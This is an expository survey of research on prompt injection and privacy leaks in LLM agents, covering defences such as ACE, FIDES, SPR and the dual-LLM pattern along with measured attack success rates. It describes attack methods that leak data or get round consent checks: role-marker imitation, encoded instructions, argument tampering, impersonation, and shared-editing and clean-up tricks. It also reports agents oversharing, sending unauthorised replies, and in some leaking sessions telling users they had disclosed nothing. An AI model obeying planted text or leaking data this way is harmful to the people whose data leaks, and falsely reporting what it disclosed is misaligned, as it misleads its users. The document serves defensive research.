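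ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, before it reads any app's description. For the airport question, the plan might be to find the airport nearest to Cali and report its name. The system then matches each step to an installed app and rejects any plan that would send data to a recipient whose label does not allow it. Finally, it carries out the plan with the apps isolated from one another, and nothing an app returns can add a step.

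This addresses a problem in label tracking, where untrusted tool descriptions make the whole context untrusted from the start. It should also keep out most of the companion tools in *Les Dissonances*, because a planner is unlikely to include a location checker, for example, if the tool's description isn't in its context.

Li, Mallick and colleagues report that ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of tests for planted instructions, as well as the attacks they had devised against IsolateGPT. InjecAgent puts its instructions in tool results, so the first result is weak evidence about requests for data in tool definitions. The attacks on IsolateGPT are more relevant because one of them used a malicious description. The paper also compares how well ACE, IsolateGPT and an earlier system protect privacy, but it lists only the attacks each design is meant to address and doesn't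 measure how often data leaked.

A malicious app can still be included in the plan if it offers a service the user wants. Isolation then limits the app to the data for its own step, but that data may be sensitive. For example, an app that books flights needs the traveller's name, date of birth and passport number, and isolating it from other apps doesn't control what its operator does with that information afterwards.

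## Experiments on injected instructions

Reports of leaks in real products show that planted instructions can work, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers choose an agent, some private data and a text for the attacker to plant, then run the agent many times and count the runs that leak the data. The attack success rate depends on the model, the attacks and the definition of success.

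### Ten agents with a secret to keep

The email theft that Evertz and colleagues staged succeeded in 198 of 200 attempts, 100 each on the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both failures came from incorrect tool calls, not refusals. But every attempt used the same planted message, aimed at the same file. The researchers had also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, almost to zero, so the 100 runs on each model were probably nearly identical. The result is good evidence that a message that works once will keep working, but little can be inferred from it about attacks in general.

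Their main experiment was broader and used ten agents built from six models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Six agents learned to call tools only from instructions in the context, while the other four used model versions that the developers had trained for tool use. Each agent had simulated email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, filled with 64 everyday entries and one confidential entry containing a secret number. The system instructions, drawn from a pool of 2,000, told the agent never to disclose the number.

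In each run the user asked for something ordinary, such as the topic of a calendar event, and the agent came across the attacker's text in one of the tools. The secret was in the same tool or a different one. This gave 20 combinations of tools, and each agent faced 100 attacks per combination, spread evenly over 14 types. Some attacks hid the instructions by encoding, translating or misspelling them. Others imitated the markers that separate one role's messages from another's, falsely stated that the user's task was finished, or used role-play borrowed from jailbreaks.

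For comparison, the researchers also asked each agent outright for the secret. Most agents disclosed it in 1 to 7% of these attempts, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in 39%. The attacks raised the rate for every model. It rose by a factor of 1.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, to about half of all attempts, and by a factor of 8 for Google's Gemma 2. These factors may understate the effect of the attacks, because every tool contained the secret when the researchers asked outright, but only one did during the attacks. Training in tool use reduced leaks by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6, except in the smallest model, which leaked 1.5 times as often with the training.

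A run counted as a leak if the agent's answer contained the secret number, even if the agent quoted the number while refusing to reveal it. The email theft test was stricter, because the agent had to send the password to the attacker in a message.

Evertz and colleagues excluded runs that ended in an explicit error, such as a failed tool call, which made up about 10% of the total. This makes sense for measuring whether a model obeys planted text, but it overstates the risk from these agents as built, because an attack also fails when its tool call fails. If 45 of 100 runs leak and ten end in errors, the reported rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. They did not apply this rule to the email theft, where they counted the two faulty runs as failed attacks.

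Larger models generally leaked more. Llama 3.1 70B leaked 7.8 times as often as the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The researchers think the smallest models often looked safe only because they used tools too badly to leak the data, for example by failing to find the file. Excluding explicit errors removes only part of this effect, since a model that calls the wrong tool without causing an error still counts as having resisted the attack.

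### A model alone and a model with one tool

Two further tests by Evertz and colleagues help separate how well models use tools from how readily they disclose secrets. In the first, the researchers gave the models no tools, put the secret in the system instructions with an order to protect it, and tried each of the 14 attacks 100 times. In the second, they put the secret in one of the four tools and told the agent to fetch the entry and return it, making 112 attempts per tool.

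| Model | Leaks with no tools | Leaks with one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Not tested | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Not tested | 30.3% |

The smallest model leaked half the time when it needed only one tool, which is consistent with it having failed at the longer tasks rather than resisted the attacks. But skill with tools can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B leaked more than the 8B version when neither model had tools. One attack that imitated the role markers succeeded 27.3 times as often on the larger model, perhaps because it had learned the markers' meaning better. Size alone doesn't reliably predict leakage either, since Qwen 2.5 72B leaked less than half as often as a Llama model of nearly the same size.

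Without tools, the models never leaked the secret in reply to 100 harmless questions. Evertz and colleagues conclude that adding a tool makes a model more vulnerable, and suspect that developers train models for safety and for tool use separately. But the tests with tools also moved the secret away from the instruction protecting it and changed the attack into a request to fetch an entry, which is what the tool is for. Whatever the cause, testing a model on its own can greatly underestimate how often it will leak as part of an agent.

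Both tests supplied the attacker's text as user input, so they measure how readily a model discloses a secret but not how well it resists instructions in a stranger's email.

### Personal details in a banking agent

Most private data is not labelled as secret. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent would leak personal details it had seen while working. They ran the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The injected text was disguised as an important message from the user, with instructions to email certain details to an outside address before continuing.

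The experiment used 16 user tasks and four versions of the planted text, which differed in the details they requested. Most models leaked something in about 20% of tests, and Llama 4 did in 40%. The attacks also lowered most models' completion rates on the users' own tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. Knowing the names of the user and the model helped the attacker slightly. In a further test of GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time with the correct names, 12.7% with generic terms, and 11.1% when one of the names was wrong.

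The type of data requested made a much larger difference. When the planted text asked only for a password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When it asked for other details and no password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of tests. The researchers attribute this to safety training that makes models less likely to reveal passwords. If so, the models' responses depended on the type of data and not on the recipient, although a stranger has no more right to a customer's address and balance than to the password. The permitted-flow policy would block all of these emails.

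Models leaked passwords more often when the injected text also asked for other details. They often sent the other details and withheld the password, which still counted as a successful attack. Counting only passwords, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked them in three of 16 tests and Llama 4 in two when the text requested one other detail. With two other details, four of the six models leaked a password at least once, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had leaked the most with one, did not. With only 16 tests per version, small differences between models are weak evidence.

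### Training, classifiers and delimiters

Developers commonly make a model less likely to obey planted text by training it, screening what it reads, or marking which parts of its context are data. None of these methods controls where data may go, so an attack that gets through can still use any outgoing channel the agent has.

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions by showing it examples and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. SecAlign, which Alizadeh and colleagues describe, uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer ignoring the planted text over following it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse.

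Training can also stop parameter manipulation, which is hard for other defences to detect. In this attack, the agent calls the tool the user's task requires, but the attacker changes an argument, such as the recipient of an email. The call looks normal because the user did ask for an email. *CounterSteer* (2026) measured this attack separately on open models. Without a defence, it succeeded 81 to 100% of the time when the planted text was on a web page. Of the defences tested, only training the model with SecAlign stopped it, and all the defences applied while the model was running failed.

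Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. A developer who counts attacks without checking how much they differ could therefore overestimate what the model has learned.

An input classifier reads incoming text before the model does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. It may be a second language model, a smaller model trained on known attacks, or a statistical test. One such test uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, considering the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with t tokens is

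PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ).

If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Encoded or scrambled text usually has much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a perplexity threshold can catch it. A fluent business email passes, as would the one Aim Labs used in EchoLeak.

OpenAI's broader objection is that a classifier has to detect lies, often without the necessary context, because the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks that fraudsters use on people. Its example, an email about a restructuring, worked in 50% of tests on ChatGPT. The email's details match ShadowLeak, an attack that Radware reported as successful in all its repeated tests. Neither company gives the number of attempts, and changes to ChatGPT between the tests could explain the difference.

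Delimiters around outside text are easy to add because the model needs no retraining, but it can still ignore the delimiters. Some developers use a random sequence of characters so that an attacker can't guess it and fake the end of the data. A related method repeats the user's request after each tool result.

Evertz and colleagues tried five defences on the four agents trained for tool use: two kinds of delimiter, a perplexity threshold, a second model as judge, and Meta's PromptGuard classifier. On average, the defences reduced leaks by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model, and Llama 3.1 70B still leaked in 24% of attempts. These figures are averaged over 20 attempts with each defence, so one defence may have worked much better than the rest.

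Alizadeh and colleagues tested defences separately on GPT-4o. On the original 16 banking tasks, using a classifier and repeating the user's request each reduced the attack success rate to zero. A tool filter, which leaves the agent only the tools it needs for the task, reduced it to 3.1%. The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks, and no defence reduced the rate to zero on the full set of 48. Repeating the request lost most of its effect. The classifier and the tool filter kept the rate near zero, but the classifier stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded most often in tasks such as looking up account information, which already require the agent to fetch and pass on personal data.

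### Injection rates in late 2026

Both studies used old models. Evertz and colleagues tested models released in 2024, running compressed versions on their own server. The newest model that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, Llama 4, is from early 2025. The leading models now resist known attacks much better.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from participants' attacks in such competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models.

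Anthropic published results from this benchmark in its September 2026 system card (a report on tests of a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. The test used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, including theft of private data, unwanted payments and destruction of files. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Among other developers' models, the success rate after 15 attempts was lowest for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and between 24% and 53% for most. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its screen. When the agent used ordinary tool calls, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

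This comparison is useful but not quite even. Claude's standard safety classifiers were on, and in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs they passed the task to an older model, Opus 4.8. The handoff hardly affected the result, since the success rate was 0.06% with it and 0.07% without it. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra protections.

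The same model's score can also change between versions of a benchmark. The Decoder, a news site, reported an attack success rate after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. The new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase, so rates from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared.

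OpenAI reports somewhat higher rates on its own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks in the chat by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in content that agents process, succeeded in 2.9 to 3.8% of tests, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, which imply that 2.87% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones succeeded. The higher success rate of indirect attacks is a problem for agents because they spend much of their time reading other people's text.

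These percentages don't show whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's, because the companies used different attacks. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how its rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

*INFUSE* (2026) tests 19 models on the same 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. Its 41,824 runs average about 2,200 per model, or roughly one for each pairing of a task with an attack. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded. More capable models were not necessarily more robust, and models rarely refused explicitly, so a user would often have had no warning. Classifiers designed to catch harmful chat messages were poor at detecting instructions planted in an agent's surroundings. Strengthening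 the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence, although its effect on ordinary work varied between models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

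### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that tests with adaptive attackers have repeatedly found higher attack success rates than the low ones measured on fixed lists, and argues that every rate should be reported with the number of attempts behind it.

An adaptive attacker plants a text, observes whether the agent ignores it, blocks it or obeys it, then revises the text and tries again. A language model can do the revising, so hundreds of attempts take little effort. The revisions depend on the defence. The attacker looks for wording that resembles normal correspondence to get past a classifier, and for a kind of request that was missing from the training examples to get past a trained model. If the defence is a delimiter, the attacker can try text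 that the model follows despite identifying it as data.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), models attacked other models, and the defending models became less resistant as the attacking models became stronger. The strongest attacker was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers also did better when they kept a database of successful strategies to reuse in later scenarios. One adaptive attacker, limited to 25 queries to the defending model, found a successful injection in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

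Anthropic reports a harder test that uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic gives results with and without its probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

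| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate on the fixed benchmark, where 15 attempts at a coding scenario succeeded 0.3% of the time. But it did much worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against Shade, with at least one attack succeeding in more than three-quarters of the scenarios. Screening inputs with probes reduced successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 4.5, though at least one attempt still succeeded in 18 scenarios.

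Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. Shade had practised on the same scenarios it faced in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target system's details, and each failed attempt could alert the defender. But some attacks also work on models they weren't developed against. Anthropic developed a set of attacks on browser agents by testing Claude Opus 4.7, and they still succeed against more recent models that lack additional safeguards.

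Shade's training also complicates comparisons between companies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan recorded 85 agent sessions, planted text written by Shade in them, and replayed them on the Beam model. The report warns that Shade had trained against Claude models, so the same attacker could make another company's model look safer than it is. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an adaptive study of 14 models, varies one factor at a time, which is one way to reduce such confusion.

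### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 1%, the defender would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

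Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overestimates the attacker's chances. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at three numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of a success if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

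The formula is close for ten attempts but far off for 100, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and an attacker's later attempts often resemble the earlier ones. In an extreme case, an average rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in 100 and never in the rest, so repeating them would not help the attacker. Shade's results show the same pattern. With probes on, 0.39% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would produce at least one success in about 54% of scenarios, but the measured figure was 11 of 40, or 27.5%. A designer therefore needs a success rate measured over a realistic number of attempts.

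An attacker can also send the same attack to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which endangers everyone whose agent summarises it. At a success rate of 1%, the email would cause ten thefts on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the victims use the same model with the same settings, the email may work on nearly all of them or on none, and the attacker can find out beforehand by testing it on their own account.

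At this scale, many thefts could still occur even if the measured rate is zero. *DefenseComposer* (2026) calculates that zero successes in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%, using a standard 95% interval. For zero successes in n runs, the upper limit of this interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, with Anthropic's protections, succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.9% of scenarios. Attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence, so the real figure could be higher still.

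## Experiments on ordinary-looking requests

A model that ignores every planted instruction can still give private data to an outsider who asks for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One agent, which managed a fictional owner's mailbox, refused to give a researcher the Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, bank details and medical information. Another agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine, after the researcher said time was running out. The study looked for failures and did not measure how common they are.

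### Contextual integrity

The first agent refused one request and granted another, though both would have released the same number to the same person. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is a way to judge the transfer itself. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) lists the five features that matter: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is sent, such as consent or a legal duty. A transfer is appropriate if all five fit the norms of the setting. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist for treatment, but not to the patient's former wife to satisfy her curiosity.

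A fixed list of secrets records only the type of information, so it would treat both transfers alike. It also can't specify how much detail is appropriate. In an example from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a couple buying a home should tell the estate agent that they need a guest room for family visits, but not that one partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. Withholding the subject altogether would spoil the search, and releasing the stored sentence would disclose too much. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), researchers have derived some norms for sharing information from legislation and others from surveys of what people consider appropriate.

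Agents often share information inappropriately even when no adversary is present. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer on everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the office-supply entries from a shopping list that also contains personal items. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios.

### The SPR defence

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, used a language model to search for better privacy instructions. Their method, which later work calls SPR, simulates three agents. The first belongs to the person the data describes and shares that data with the second, the sender. The third, the recipient, tries to get the data from the sender by email or another messaging application. The search alternates between rewriting the recipient's instructions to extract more data and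 rewriting the sender's instructions to leak less.

Zhang and Yang scored each run by leak velocity, which counts early leaks more heavily. If there are K sensitive items and the sender leaks item i in its lᵢ-th action, the score is

s = (1/K) × Σ (1 − log lᵢ / log(lᵢ + 1)),

where an item that never leaks adds nothing. A leak in the first action scores 1, in the second 0.37 and in the third 0.21. The table shows how the average changed over five scenarios as each side adapted.

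| Recipient's method | Sender's instructions | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General privacy reminder | 3.4% |
| False claims of consent and urgency | General privacy reminder | 76.0% |
| False claims of consent and urgency | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Message posing as that person | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 42.2% |
| Message posing as that person | Check identity and consent in fixed stages | 7.1% |

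The last set of instructions requires the model to act as a state machine, a procedure with fixed stages and rules for moving between them. When a request for information arrives, the model must check who sent it, ignore impersonation and forwarded consent, and ask the person concerned for permission. It must then wait, verify that the reply comes from that person's own account, and share the data only if the reply grants consent. These instructions also worked in 100 other scenarios, where leak velocity was 2.9 to 4.9%. They helped weaker models less, probably because those models don't follow long instructions reliably.

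### Three attacks on the SPR defence

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) got around these instructions without defeating any of the checks. They assume the tools are honest and the adversary can only send messages and share documents. In their main example, Jane Thompson's agent holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis. His former wife, Emily Evans, wants it, but Mark has not agreed to share it with her.

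In the first attack, Emily makes the disclosure look like shared editing. She creates a page of professional notes, fills in part of it and leaves a section for Jane. Jane's agent completes the section with what it knows about Mark's health. In one recorded run, the model's reasoning described the job as internal coordination that "doesn't seem to require the consent state machine".

In the clean-up attack, Emily learns Mark's diagnosis without the agent writing it. Her page lists true and false statements about Mark's health, and she asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false ones and leaves the true ones. Its choice of what to delete leaks at most one bit per statement. Emily has to include the right diagnosis in the list, which is easier for someone who knows Mark. *AgentTell* (2026) found similar leaks in agents that use a web browser, where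 opening the guide for a particular subscription reveals which one the user has. In 34.5% of the sessions that leaked, the agent told its user that it had disclosed no personal details.

The remaining attack separates the request from the disclosure. Emily emails the agent and asks it to reply only that the job is complete, without any details. A shared page contains an instruction to give a full account of Mark's case. The reply is harmless, and the model does not connect the page with the email that prompted the work. Shim and colleagues distinguish their attacks from prompt injection, but this one resembles it because the agent reads the instruction to disclose on a page while handling another task.

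Shim and colleagues ran each attack three times in 105 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. They compared the new attacks with two that the SPR search had produced. They also ran the search for one more round, which gave a stricter version of the staged instructions. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Attack | Consent check | Fixed stages | Stricter stages |
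|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the person concerned (SPR) | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Excuses for skipping consent (SPR) | 3.6% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Shared editing | 31.8% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Clean-up | 54.7% | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| Two channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% |

In one passage the paper gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the two-channel attack, which would not change the comparison.

### A check that the model has to start

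Shim and colleagues attribute these results to the first condition in the staged instructions. The procedure starts only if the model decides that a message is a request for information, and the model bases that decision on text the adversary wrote. If the adversary can make the message look like something else, the procedure never starts, and stricter checks at later stages make no difference.

The figures fit this explanation. The simple consent check applies to everything the agent sends out, whereas the staged procedure applies only after a request, and all three new attacks leaked more under the staged procedure. The extra stages gave more protection only against the attacks the search had already found. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks with the staged instructions, 44.7% compared with 75.9% with the simple check. The two sets of instructions differ in other ways too, so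 the comparison does not prove the explanation.

The argument shows that the safeguard depends on the model's judgement, but not how often that judgement must fail. Nearly half the items in the shared-editing attack stayed private, and a better model might recognise more of these requests. Shim and colleagues repeated that attack with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which leaked 59.2% and 61.9%, but both models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

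Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an argument that would apply to any model. Suppose an email states that a department head has approved a payment, and the agent cannot check whether this is true. The email looks the same either way, so the agent must act on it with the same probability p. It then acts on a fraction p of the false claims and blocks a fraction 1 − p of the true ones. These two error rates always add up to 1, so an agent that acts on only 10% of the false claims blocks 90% of the true ones.

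This trade-off disappears if the agent can verify the claim. Jane's agent could have asked Mark, and the SPR instructions told it to, but the model never reached that step. One remedy is to run the check on every outgoing message or edit, however the model judges the request. FLOWSEAL, the defence Shim and colleagues built, follows this principle.

### Gains from instructions and training

Better judgement still prevents many leaks. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents some information to share and some to protect. Without a defence, an agent protected 35.5% of the private items. Instructions improved by automated search raised this to 89.0%, but the figure fell to 55.1% once the attackers adapted to those instructions.

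A small second model, which Wen and colleagues trained on recorded leaks, did better. It reads each new message and advises the agent on what to share. With this advice, the agent protected 89.7% of private items, or 79.5% after the attackers adapted. In 100 new scenarios, the agent protected 94.2% of private items and passed on 80.6% of what it should have shared. The advising model also reads the adversary's text, so Shim and colleagues' argument implies that an adversary could mislead it too. The results suggest that training can make this harder, though about one private item in five still leaked to adaptive attackers. Wen and colleagues published six months before the three new attacks, so their results don't show how well the advising model would work against them.

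*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also reports substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures after training on only about 700 synthetic examples. Results depend heavily on what the training rewards. When Wen and colleagues optimised instructions for privacy alone, the agent protected 98.6% of private items but shared only 45.7% of the information the other party needed.

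A clear instruction from the user can help as much as training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asks for an internal task and a message to an outsider. The user has authorised only the internal task. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This depends on the user foreseeing the problem, and people usually give vaguer instructions.

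Training a model to resist planted instructions does not replace this kind of judgement. SecAlign, the only defence that stopped parameter manipulation in *CounterSteer*, made unauthorised replies more common in a test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. They asked an agent only to summarise some emails, one of which mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply in 49.8% of cases, and the version trained with SecAlign did so in 85.1%.

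### Agents that deal with other agents

In *ConVerse*, a user's assistant negotiates with the agent of a travel company, estate agency or insurer. The assistant can read the user's emails, finances and medical history, and must agree on a plan that suits the user. The company's agent helps with the plan but also asks for private details, giving a plausible reason each time, such as asking about retirement plans supposedly to find a home that suits an active life. Gomaa and colleagues wrote 611 such requests for 12 fictional users. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), the company's agent drops a request after a few turns if the assistant resists, so a more persistent agent might obtain more.

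In the travel scenarios, the success rate ranged from 27.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5% for GPT-5. In the insurance and property scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data much more often when it was closely related to the task. It gave excessive detail in 91 to 94% of tests where the company needed a general version of the information. It disclosed related but unnecessary facts in 78 to 83% of tests, and unrelated facts in 58 to 72%. Health information leaked in 96% of attempts by the insurer but only 50% by the estate agency. Relevance evidently affects what the model discloses, and an adversary can exploit this by supplying a reason why the data is relevant.

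Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. Zhang and Yang found the reverse, with leak velocity falling by about half when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the sender. The tasks may explain the difference. An assistant in *ConVerse* must share information to make a good plan, so a model that does more of the work has more chances to overshare, whereas Zhang and Yang's sender didn't need to share anything sensitive. But similarly useful agents can leak at very different rates. Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the travel plans as GPT-5 but leaked in 55.8% of tests, and *Capable but Careless* reports that leak rates differed by more than 80 percentage points between equally useful agents.

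Agents can also encourage each other to disclose private data by example. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran 2,533 agents on a simulated discussion site for 25 days, each with a fictional owner's private profile. An agent was several times more likely to disclose something after another agent did so in the same thread; the paper gives both 5.1 and 8 times. The thread's topic may explain part of this, since agents in some communities leaked far more than those in others. In a separate test with posts designed to encourage disclosure, leak rates stayed above 37.8% even when agents had explicit privacy instructions.

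### Simulated people and model judges

Most of these experiments use invented people and rely on models to simulate nearly every role. In the standard SPR simulation, the person concerned never answers a request for consent. A real Mark might refuse, agree without reading, or call Jane to ask about it. The simulated adversaries also differ from human ones. Zhang and Yang note that their impersonation messages, sent from the attacker's own account, would never fool a person. A real former wife might write less skilfully than a model but know much more about Mark.

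Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the users, private data and attacks for *ConVerse* and was also one of the models tested. GPT-5 graded every model, including itself. The grades depend on earlier judgments about which disclosures are inappropriate, and Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments vary between cultures. The rates for excessive detail are especially sensitive to these judgments, because someone had to decide how general an acceptable answer should be.

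Models seem to be fairly reliable at the narrower task of spotting a known fact in a message. Zhang and Yang's judge agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 actions. Errors of that size barely affect a leak rate of 75.6%, but they could account for much of a rate of 1.9%. Shim and colleagues tried three judges on the shared-editing attack and got rates between 50.5% and 52.2%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge, though all three could make the same mistakes. Spotting a leak in the clean-up attack is harder, because the judge has to infer it from what the agent left in place.

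Tests on real services are few and small. Zhang and Yang tried impersonation on GPT-5.1 in a browser with a live Outlook account and succeeded in three of five attempts. Shim and colleagues ran the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, against a different defence in which a model reviews each transfer. The agent leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items. But the page also asked for exact diagnostic wording, and the test counted only facts that the agent wrote out word for word. The result confirms that a misleading task description can work on live services, but it doesn't show that an agent leaks data there by failing to delete it.

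*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) studied a live platform where real people's agents post in public. It found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners that was not in their public settings. The information ranged from details of the owner's job to health and financial problems. Some owners may not have minded the milder disclosures.

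## Tests of agents that keep untrusted text from the planning model

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two models so that the one that plans never reads planted text and therefore cannot obey it. The privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, carries data between the two models and runs the tool calls.

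Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. When the privileged model requests a summary of that variable, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary in a second variable, and returns only its name. The privileged model writes a reply containing the second name, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply. With this design, the planted instructions in the email theft that Evertz and colleagues staged would have reached only a model that cannot open files or send mail.

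The quarantined model's own text must not reach the privileged model either, because it could repeat the planted instructions. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single programming mistake removes the protection if it lets outside text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the user, for example by asking them to paste an encoded string into a website. Because the controller displays text that an attacker may have influenced, the application still has to control links and images.

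### How FIDES hides a tool result

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, combines Willison's pattern with labels. It hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive. One cycle works as follows:

1. The planner's model reads the conversation so far, which normally starts as trusted and public, and requests a tool call.
2. The software checks the call against the policy and runs the tool, which returns a result with labels on its parts.
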